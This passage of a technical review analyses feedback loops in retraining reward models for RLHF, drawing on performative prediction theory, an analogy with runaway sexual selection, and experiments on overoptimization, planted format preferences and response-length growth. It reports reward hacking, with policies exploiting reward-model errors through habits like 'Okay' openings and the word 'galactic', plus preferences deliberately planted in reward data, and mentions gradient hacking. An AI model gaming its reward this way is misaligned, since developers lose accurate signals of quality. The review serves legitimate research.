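A more general theory of retraining gives the same threshold. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers repeated retraining of a model on data that the model itself has influenced. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower may default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back.

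Their condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The other two describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes: γ is a lower bound on how sharply it curves around its minimum, and L limits how fast its slope changes. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for L.) Retraining converges to a single stable model if

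ε × L/γ < 1

and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most this product. It has the same role as βk with a fixed reference.

One of their examples is nearly identical to the two-variable model. A forecaster predicts the bias of a coin, which depends partly on the forecast. If μ is the coin's own bias and θ is the forecast bias, the actual bias is μ + εθ. Each retraining sets the next θ to μ + εθ, and the forecasts level off at μ/(1 − ε). Replacing μ with βd and ε with βk gives the limit for a feature with a fixed reference.

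The forecast with the smallest error is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is more extreme than the stable forecast. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining settles at 0.14, but a forecaster who accounted for the forecast's influence on the coin would choose 0.25, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Similarly, developers who chose reward models for their accuracy on the resulting policy's answers could end up favoring ones that make raters' choices more predictable, whether or not the answers are better.

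*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for an ε between half the threshold and the threshold, retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error. A feature can therefore level off at a bad value.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions does not hold. In one example, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Reward models generally don't satisfy the assumption about curvature, because they are neural networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that there is no guarantee without this assumption, but Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, prove convergence without it by defining sensitivity differently. When data are limited, the original guarantee requires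 ε to be below half the threshold, and it ensures only that the model ends up close to the stable one.

A more basic limit for RLHF is that the theory assumes deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is reasonable when the reference is fixed, because the reward model then determines the policy, which determines the answers that raters compare. If the reference moves, the answers also depend on all the earlier rounds, so the theorem doesn't apply to the case in which runaway is easiest.

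### Several models in one loop

Models also learn from each other's outputs, and loops that are stable separately can be unstable together. Suppose two developers train on fixed references with βk = 0.6 each, and when the feature rises in one policy, it also widens the other's reward gap, with strength 0.5. If the feature rises equally in both, the effective multiplier is 1.1.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove a version of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for two models that train on mixtures of real data, their own outputs and each other's. They define a number κ from each model's sensitivity, curvature and smoothness, and show that the pair converges if κ is below 1, whichever model updates first. If the two models are alike, κ is below 1 only when ε × L/γ is below 1/4 for each, compared with 1 for a model on its own. Pairs with κ of 1 or more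 may still converge.

They also prove that a large enough share of real data in every round guarantees convergence, because real data make the training mixture less sensitive to the models. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for users whose tastes drift. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. Neither theorem helps much in choosing a proportion. In the second, one round can magnify a difference between two generators by a factor of up to about 139, assuming standard Bradley–Terry choices. For that bound to guarantee convergence, users' picks would have to make up less than 0.7% of the training data. This is a worst-case figure, and real loops would probably still converge with a far larger share of users' picks.

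Linked loops can also reverse the effect of a preference. Zhang, Wei and Zhang trained two image generators, each on half real images and half images picked by a simulated user. One user preferred warm colors and the other cool colors. Adding more of the warm user's picks made the first generator's images warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator, but made them cooler when that share was larger. Their small algebraic example of this reversal is less convincing. Retraining with its numbers never reaches the equilibrium in question, because one direction of error grows by a factor of 1.64 in each full cycle.

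The starting point can also matter when different groups filter the same outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model whose owner and users both select what it learns from. The paper proves that no such scheme based on Bradley–Terry choices can simultaneously keep the outputs diverse, give both groups equal influence and make the result independent of where the model began.

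### Concentration without a preference

Outputs can become more concentrated even if nobody's preference grows. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) models a recommender that retrains on a mixture of choices people made themselves and choices they left to the recommender. It measures concentration as the probability that two random recommendations are the same, and proves that expected concentration rises with every round.

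The proof also shows that each option's expected share never changes, so this only looks like a runaway. Concentration rises because each round uses a finite sample, and the recommender copies that sample's random variation. The rise is also bounded. With two equally popular options, 100 choices by people and 100 by the recommender, concentration goes from 0.5 to only about 0.507. Chance decides which option gains, much as it moves populations along Lande's line of equilibria.

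The two effects can combine. If d is zero and βk is above 1, the coupling will amplify any accidental rise or fall in a feature, so which feature is amplified would depend on chance.

### How the loop compares with sexual selection

With a fixed reference, the two-variable model has the same end points as Lande's model of trait and preference.

| Lande's model | Reward model loop |
| --- | --- |
| Trait's distance from its survival optimum | Rise in log-odds, x |
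| Preference, p | Reward gap, d + kx |
| Strength of sexual relative to natural selection, b/c | Optimization strength, β |
| Preference gained per unit of trait, B/G | Coupling, k |
| Preference learned from experience, Ψ | The part of k that comes from raters' exposure |
| No natural selection on the trait, c = 0 | Moving reference |
| No genetic covariance, B = 0 (sensory bias) | k = 0 |

A population with b/c = 2, B/G = 0.3 and a starting preference of 1 ends with a trait of 5 and a preference of 2.5. A policy with the corresponding values, β = 2, k = 0.3 and d = 1, likewise ends with x = 5 and a gap of 2.5. Lande's condition for a runaway corresponds to βk > 1.

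Runaway sexual selection and reward model retraining follow the same algebra but have different causes. Mate choice links trait and preference automatically because offspring inherit both. A policy and a reward model have no joint offspring, and k can be positive, zero or negative depending on who labels the answers and which model the developers start from. The closest equivalent to shared inheritance is training each new reward model from the latest policy.

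A peahen's preference passes to her daughters unless something selects against it, whereas developers refit the reward model to labels in every round. A preference that no rater shares should mostly disappear, unless it comes from the base model or from gaps in the comparisons. Refitting is therefore a stronger check on runaway than anything in Lande's model, where selection acts on the preference only through males. However, natural selection acts against an ornament because it is harmful, while the KL penalty pulls the policy back to the reference whether the change was harmful or useful. This gives developers a reason to weaken the penalty that has no counterpart in evolution.

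### Kidd's essay and its critics

Ryan Kidd compared runaway selection with machine learning in *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* (2022). Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which a model with its own goal manipulates its training to protect that goal. Kidd concludes that runaway selection is not an example, because no agent chooses the ornament. It does show that a search that improves in small steps can settle on a convenient proxy for its target and keep following it. Tail size gives peahens quicker feedback than waiting to see which males survive, and once peahens rely on it, small-tailed males attract fewer mates even if they are fitter.

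Kidd draws two lessons that bear on reward models. The first is that a feature can dominate a system's behavior for reasons other than its usefulness. The second is that outer pressure, such as predation, must be stronger than the inner pressure from the start, because mild outer pressure lets the inner process run away. The two-variable model is consistent with the second lesson to the extent that a tighter KL penalty lowers βk. But the penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so it acts as outer pressure towards quality only if the reference policy was good.

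A commenter objected that the feedback in Fisher's process should be negative. Suppose most females prefer males with an ornament of size 0.5, while the best size for survival is 0. A female who wants successful sons should then choose a male somewhere between 0 and 0.5, which would lower the preferred size. One reply suggested that larger ornaments might keep indicating fitter males, or that the preference might have enough momentum to overshoot for a few generations.

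The objection is sound for a preference for a particular size, and Lande and Arnold likewise found that such absolute preferences make a runaway much harder. The objection does not hold for a preference for "more than the others", because the target changes as the males change. It also assumes that females adopt whichever preference is best for them, but in Lande's model the preference rises because the genes for it tend to be inherited with the genes for the ornament. Neither suggestion in the reply includes this association.

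The same distinction applies to raters. A rater who wants answers of about 400 words and one who always prefers the longer answer will give identical labels while all the answers are under 400 words. Once the answers exceed that length, only the first rater will prefer the shorter answer in each pair.

### Predictions that separate runaway from sensory bias

Sensory bias (k = 0) and runaway differ in ways that experimenters could check.

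- On a fixed set of matched pairs, sensory bias predicts the same gap in every round. Runaway predicts a gap that widens by more each round. A gap that widens by less each round points to a positive coupling below the threshold with a fixed reference.

- Experimenters can edit the feature into 2%, 20% or 50% of the answers, collect labels from randomly assigned groups of similar raters, and train a reward model on each set. Under sensory bias, all the gaps should be equal. This measures k directly and rules out other causes, such as a change of raters.

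- If developers stop retraining the reward model but keep training the policy with a fixed reference, a runaway should stop. Under sensory bias, freezing the reward model should make no difference. With a moving reference the feature will keep spreading in both cases, so the test is less clear.

- Under sensory bias with a fixed reference, the final rise in log-odds is proportional to β. Near the threshold for a runaway it is far more sensitive. With d = 0.05 and k = 0.08, raising β from 10 to 12 increases the final rise from 2.5 to 15, whereas with k = 0 it goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

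- A preference that comes from the base model should favor the same features every time the developers repeat the whole process. If chance sets off the runaway, separate runs should amplify different features, or push the same feature in opposite directions. Sampling drift also gives different results in different runs, but without any widening of the gap.

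## Experiments on overoptimization with retrained reward models

Most experiments on retraining measure the quality of a policy's answers, not the size of any reward gap. They concern overoptimization, which means training past the point where quality starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward gaps for features that raters don't care about should shrink from round to round if retraining corrects the reward model's mistakes, and widen, making the coupling k positive, if it reinforces them.

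### A large reward model as the labeller

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human labels on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized against them. Since the gold model could score any answer, they could track its score, which stood in for the true reward, throughout optimization.

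The true reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early improvement and b the damage from the reward model's errors. (Gao and colleagues write α and β.) Larger reward models had a smaller b. Quality returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and at 7.4 times under the second. For instance, if quality under reinforcement learning peaks at a KL of 30, the whole gain is lost by a KL of about 220.

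Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

They did not run repeated rounds, but they worked out what their curve implies for them. Suppose training covers a total distance d in n equal rounds, and each new reward model starts the curve afresh from the latest policy. Each round gains (d/n) × (a − b × log(d/n)), so together they give

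true reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log n)

Retraining adds the last term. At the distance where a single round would lose its whole gain, two rounds would reach 1.9 times the single-round peak, three rounds 3.0 times and four rounds 3.8 times. Each extra round helps less than the one before. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test.

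### Fresh labels from people

Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the first reward model is unreliable on the better answers that training produces because it has seen few answers that deserve a high score. Anthropic had already tried to fix this by having crowdworkers compare answers from the best policies so far, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each new reward model learned from these comparisons as well as the earlier ones. The developers worried that policies lose variety during reinforcement learning, so they collected answers from several versions at once.

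Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy, but it had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies of 52 billion parameters each. One used about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other used the same number, split evenly among early answers, best-of-N answers and answers from the retrained policies. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy with the newer data, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

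The newer comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models but only 67% of pairs from the retrained policies. As answers improve, the differences between them get smaller, so a slight preference for an irrelevant feature can decide more of the comparisons.

New labels correct a policy's habit only if the habit affects how raters answer the question they are asked. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two answers when probing the models for harmful behavior. From these choices, the reward model could learn what to avoid but very little about how to answer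 a sensitive question thoughtfully. More labels of the same kind would have had the same defect. The developers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

### Four rounds with a constant labeller

Wolf and colleagues combined the gold-model design with repeated retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million (160 million in some runs) and the gold model 7 billion. Each of the four rounds added 1,000 labelled pairs, and every new reward model started from the same checkpoint. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four.

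In the first round, the policy's true reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and fell below zero. Zero is arbitrary on this scale, so the steepness of the fall matters more than the sign. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original finetuned model stayed above zero even at high KL. With each round, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores, and the true reward at a given KL rose. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, roughly as Gao and colleagues' formula suggests. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration. At high KL, the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores still drifted apart in every round, though fastest in the first.

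Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 drawn from all rounds so far, or on the pooled comparisons from all those rounds. Pooling worked best, most clearly at KL values between 50 and 200. It probably owes most of its lead to having four times as much data by the end, since sampling from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest round. Both of those methods still did much better than a single round. They used no more comparisons than the first round did, so newer comparisons must help in themselves.

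A thousand comparisons is very few, since reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what any number of comparisons can achieve when true rewards follow a bell curve. The gain in average true reward is at most

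σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favorable case, p = 1, the limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.2σ for 4,000. With 1,000 comparisons, a KL above 7.6 no longer raises the limit. Wolf and colleagues' policies went far beyond that, although reinforcement learning uses up much of its KL on changes that have nothing to do with reward.

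Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted growth, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. All the comparisons came from a single fixed policy, so the result shows only the effect of adding more comparisons of the same kind. It suggests that pooling helps modestly, and less as the pool grows, unless the new comparisons also cover new kinds of answers.

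Developers can also combine the reward models themselves. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using only the newest model. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved results a lot, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

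The starting point of each round's policy made a large difference, and restarting from the original finetuned model was the most reliable option. When a policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the finetuned model and used the same method of sampling comparisons improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to falling entropy. They also tried starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. These policies improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

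This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But their formula also predicts a loss in any round that goes on too long, and Wolf and colleagues' rounds lasted 6,000 steps whether or not quality had begun to fall. Policies carried over from round to round might do much better if developers stopped each round when quality was near its peak.

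Restarting also keeps the rises in a feature like "notably" from adding up across rounds, much as a fixed reference does.

### Why retraining was corrective

Fresh labels can remove an accidental preference. Suppose the gold model's scores don't depend on the word "notably", but the first reward model, by chance, scores answers containing it 0.1 higher. When 2% of answers contain the word, about 39 of 1,000 random pairs have it in exactly one answer. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the error in the fitted gap is typically about 0.32. If the word then spreads to half of the answers, about 500 pairs differ in this way and the typical error falls to 0.09. As the word spreads, the new labels provide more evidence for correcting the reward model, so k is negative.

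Wolf and colleagues' design also ruled out the two sources of positive coupling discussed earlier, because the labeller never changed and no reward model was built from the latest policy. Their results are good evidence that retraining against a constant, independent standard is corrective overall. They provide little evidence about what happens when human raters get used to a style, or when developers build the reward model from the latest policy.

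Wolf and colleagues also did not track any single feature. A feature could spread even as the true reward rises, because the gold model is itself a reward model and may have weak preferences of its own. If it slightly favors the word "notably", the word's spread will count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the broader limitation that a gold model reveals errors in learning the labels but not differences between the labels and what people want.

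The correction also weakens when a feature becomes nearly universal, because mixed pairs, in which only one answer has the word, are as rare when 98% of answers contain it as when 2% do. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports a five-round experiment in which a bias saturated and then weakened once both answers in most pairs carried it, but the weakening came with a loss of quality. In an exact Bradley–Terry fit, a shortage of mixed pairs would only make the estimate of the reward gap less certain. Real reward models train for a limited time, so they may learn a smaller gap when fewer pairs reveal it.

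### When retraining reinforces errors

Retraining a reward model with a constant labeller doesn't guarantee that its errors will be corrected. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits a reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. They demonstrated it in a simulation where each answer was a point in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network trained to predict the true reward from only the 50 most recent answers. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it.

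Collapse was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network did substantially better. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that a larger reward model helped. A small model can become more accurate on some answers only by becoming less accurate on others, so correcting one error can create another. Keeping only recent answers probably makes this worse, because the model is then no longer trained on the kinds of answers that have stopped appearing.

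Gauthier and colleagues argue that standard training goes wrong because it ignores the policy's influence on the next reward model. One of their remedies adjusts each answer's reward by roughly the amount its score changed when the reward model was last retrained. If the score fell, the reward model was probably overrating the answer, so the adjustment lowers its reward further. They tested this on a billion-parameter language model over 500 short iterations, with another language model supplying the labels. The adjusted version beat the standard loop in 55% of the decided comparisons on 817 test questions. A version that computed the adjustment from the labeller's true preferences won 63%. Neither result shows that the standard loop reinforced its errors, since it may only have improved more slowly.

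The remedy assumes that retraining makes scores more accurate. With an adjustment weight of 1, it would count a gap that has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06 as 0.02, and one that has risen from 0.10 to 0.14 as 0.18. If raters' tastes were drifting towards whatever the policy produced, the remedy would therefore speed up runaway amplification.

### Updating the reward during training

Several systems from 2026 update the reward while the policy trains rather than at the end of a round. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model on a video generator's current samples, and argues that the main problem is a lack of supervision on the new kinds of samples that optimization produces. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains a model that grades the evidence a policy cites, using only grades consistent with the final outcome. This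 filter gives the loop an outside standard. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), without such a standard the policy and evaluator might settle together into a new and less visible form of exploitation.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked individual features while training a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against a fixed reward model, on either counselling conversations or short stories. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy amplified both features while the reward models' preferences stayed constant. Scores on an outside counselling test peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward model's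 score kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues then retrained the counselling reward model to give lower scores to replies with the habits they had found. They added 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000 comparisons. In each new pair, a high-scoring reply with none of the habits beat a reply with at least one. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, quality rose and fell as before, but the policy developed mostly different habits. This suggests that retraining removed or weakened particular preferences but left others that the policy could exploit. The experiment differs somewhat from ordinary retraining because they chose the winning replies by rule instead of asking the psychologists whose judgements had trained the first reward model. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so the usual accuracy check did not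 reveal that their preferences differed.

Their own method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model searches a sample of answers for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can write a penalty for one of them. A second model then checks every answer, and each penalty that applies lowers the answer's reward by 0.5 points. The penalties make k negative by design, because a habit has to spread before the first model detects and penalizes it. Use of "Okay" grew just as it had without the method until a penalty for it took effect.

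With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80, and the final score on a creative writing test was 60.5, compared with 54.8 for the reward model alone. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system removed their penalties. The most common ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed until the end of training.

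## Experiments on format and response length

Formatting and length are easy to count, so they provide much of the direct evidence on how a preference for one feature spreads through training. Experimenters can also add a formatting preference to the comparison data and track it through to the policy.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first measured the format preferences of existing models. They took answers containing bold text, lists, emojis or another pattern, removed the pattern, and checked which version each model favored. GPT-4 Turbo favored the original in 80% of pairs for bold text and 73.5% for emojis, and nearly all the other pairs were ties. One open model favored the version with emojis in 95.5% of pairs, and another did so in 15%.

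The researchers then planted preferences for particular patterns in new reward models. They started from a public set of comparisons, deleted those that contained the pattern, and added a few in which an answer with the pattern beat the same answer without it. The table shows the percentage of 200 test pairs in which the reward model scored the version with the pattern higher.

| Planted share of the comparisons | Bold text | Lists |
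| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

With 200 pairs, chance can shift a result by about 7 points either way, so most of the individual steps may be noise. The increases from 66% to 88% for bold text and from 51% to 71.5% for lists are too large to be noise. These percentages measure how often a reward model favors the pattern, but not by how much, because a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 10.

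The planted pairs were a small share of the data, but after the deletions they were the only mixed pairs left, whereas an ordinary dataset would contain many others. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the comparisons without deleting or planting anything, and it still favored bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%.

### From the reward model to the policy

The next experiment used a reward model that had learned to prefer both bold text and lists from training data containing 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. In best-of-N sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

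Training had a larger effect. It started from a different version of Llama 3 8B that used almost no bold text. Offline DPO sampled answers to about 60,000 prompts and trained on them all at once. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds, sampled new answers from the latest policy in each round, and changed the reference model as training went on. The reward model stayed fixed throughout.

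| Percentage of answers with | Bold text | Lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 |

After its first round, iterative DPO had produced about as much bold text and as many lists as offline DPO did with three times the data. The exact solution for a moving reference predicts that each round raises the log-odds of a pattern by the same amount, but the later rounds added less. Offline DPO raised the log-odds of bold text by about 2.5. If each of the three rounds had added that much, roughly 86% of answers would have contained bold text, compared with the actual 27%. For lists, the same calculation gives roughly 80%, compared with the actual 56%.

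The planted pairs may not have caused most of the rise. Zhang and colleagues report no online run with a reward model trained without them, but they list two models that other groups trained from the same starting point on ordinary preference data. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. In the offline experiments, even the reward model with no planted pairs made bold text and lists more common.

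### How much reward came from length

Response length has no upper limit, unlike the use of bold text. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the reward that PPO gains comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (automatically generated conversations).

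They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. Any gain within a group could not come from a shift towards longer groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
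| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which may be why other features mattered more there.

The last two rows show a weak preference getting stronger before any policy training. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, but among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each comparison during training. The model learned little besides length, which was easy to learn. It stayed unsure about most comparisons, and where it was confident, rightly or wrongly, it usually favored the longer answer.

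They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO scored 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges' own preference for length can't fully explain this. The WebGPT answers trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, whereas choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens and only 48%. Training for length must have improved something else as well, perhaps by making answers more descriptive.

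More recent judges still favor length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper on preference tuning, a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on pairs in which the larger model's answer was always marked as preferred.

### Length over successive rounds

If a preference for length strengthens from round to round, answers should lengthen by more each time. But growth can also accelerate under a constant preference if the variance of length increases. In the earlier example, answers averaged 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and one round added 50 words. That increase equals β times the reward per word times the variance of length. If the standard deviation doubles when the average reaches 600 words, the variance quadruples and the next round adds 200 words. Steady or slowing growth is therefore evidence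 against a runaway, but acceleration alone doesn't show that the preference is strengthening.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed reward model and a moving reference. Without a length penalty, answers averaged about 5,600 characters by the third round, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. They don't state the unit, but it is almost certainly characters, since Zhang and colleagues found that answers on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval, averaged 239 to 325 words, or roughly 1,400 to 2,000 characters.

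The long answers repeated themselves. Their length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often they would beat GPT-4's if both were equally long, was 12%. Another table in the paper lists 45.5% for the same method with no round given, so that figure may come from an earlier round.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write and judge answers, so the judge also changed during training. They first finetuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each later round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and gave each a score out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the resulting model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

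Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated this with two smaller models. For comparison, they also trained one of these models with a fixed external reward model and with its own implied reward, which DPO computes from the policy's probabilities. The table gives average answer lengths in characters.

| Model and source of preferences | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
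| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, own judgements | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | not run |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, own judgements | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| Mistral 7B, own judgements | 965 | 1,027 | 1,125 | 1,192 |
| Mistral 7B, implied reward | 952 | 1,097 | 1,218 | 1,390 |
| Mistral 7B, fixed reward model | 945 | 1,147 | 1,271 | 1,291 |
| OpenChat 7B, fixed reward model | 1,376 | 2,058 | only in a graph | about 5,600 |

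Llama 2 70B's answers grew by 460 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second. A strengthening preference for length would produce this pattern, but the second round also used more training pairs (6,942, compared with 3,964 in the first). Per thousand pairs, answers grew by about 9% in the first round and 7% in the second. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly after each round, from 78.7% to 81.7% overall, but this doesn't show whether the judge gave more weight to length.

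Zhou and colleagues used the same number of prompts in every round, which makes their results a better test. With its own judgements, Mistral 7B Instruct lengthened its responses by 367, 530 and 425 characters in successive rounds, and the weaker Mistral 7B lengthened its responses by 62, 98 and 67. In both cases, growth sped up and then slowed down. Growth under the implied reward was roughly steady, at 145, 121 and 172 characters. Under the fixed reward model, growth fell from 202 characters to 124 and then almost stopped, at 20.

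The difference between the last two could mean that a policy's own preferences sustain growth that a fixed reward model would not. But each sequence seems to come from a single run, and the reward models differ in other ways.

The fastest growth occurred with a fixed reward model, whose preference couldn't have strengthened between rounds. OpenChat's answers grew by 682 characters in the first round and then by an average of about 1,770 per round. The first round differed from the others in using existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Without an exact figure for round 2, it is impossible to tell whether growth was still accelerating at the end.

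Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the preference for length more directly in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They used a model's implicit reward to choose the best and worst of 16 answers, and the best were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst. They report this gap only for the first round. Gaps from later rounds would still be hard to interpret, because the gap also widens when answers vary more in length.

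A more direct test would have each round's judge score the same pairs of short and long answers, but none of these papers reports one. For the self-judging models, this test would require only the saved models and one set of pairs. Without it, the evidence fits a constant preference about as well as a changing one.

### Length growth without a preference for length

Some length growth comes from the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, samples several answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original version then divides each answer's contribution to training by the number of tokens in the answer.

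*RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains how dividing a response's advantage by its length in tokens can teach the policy to write short correct answers and long wrong ones, even if the reward depends only on correctness. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so long wrong answers are discouraged less per token. Correct answers get a stronger push per token when they are short.

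According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the overall effect depends on the policy's accuracy, with high accuracy leading to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related method, correct answers dominate the updates, and answers tend to keep getting shorter.

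*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO. But that difference can exist before training, since hard questions tend to need longer answers. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to grade-school mathematics questions averaged 281 tokens before GRPO and 295 after 100 steps, while correct ones stayed at 212. This increase is small and comes from only 100 test questions.

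A later version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this reduces the bias but makes the updates noisier. Runaway amplification is hard to identify under GRPO because longer answers need not reflect a reward gap. Scoring matched pairs with the reward model would distinguish a reward gap from GRPO's bias.

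### Penalties and separate reward heads

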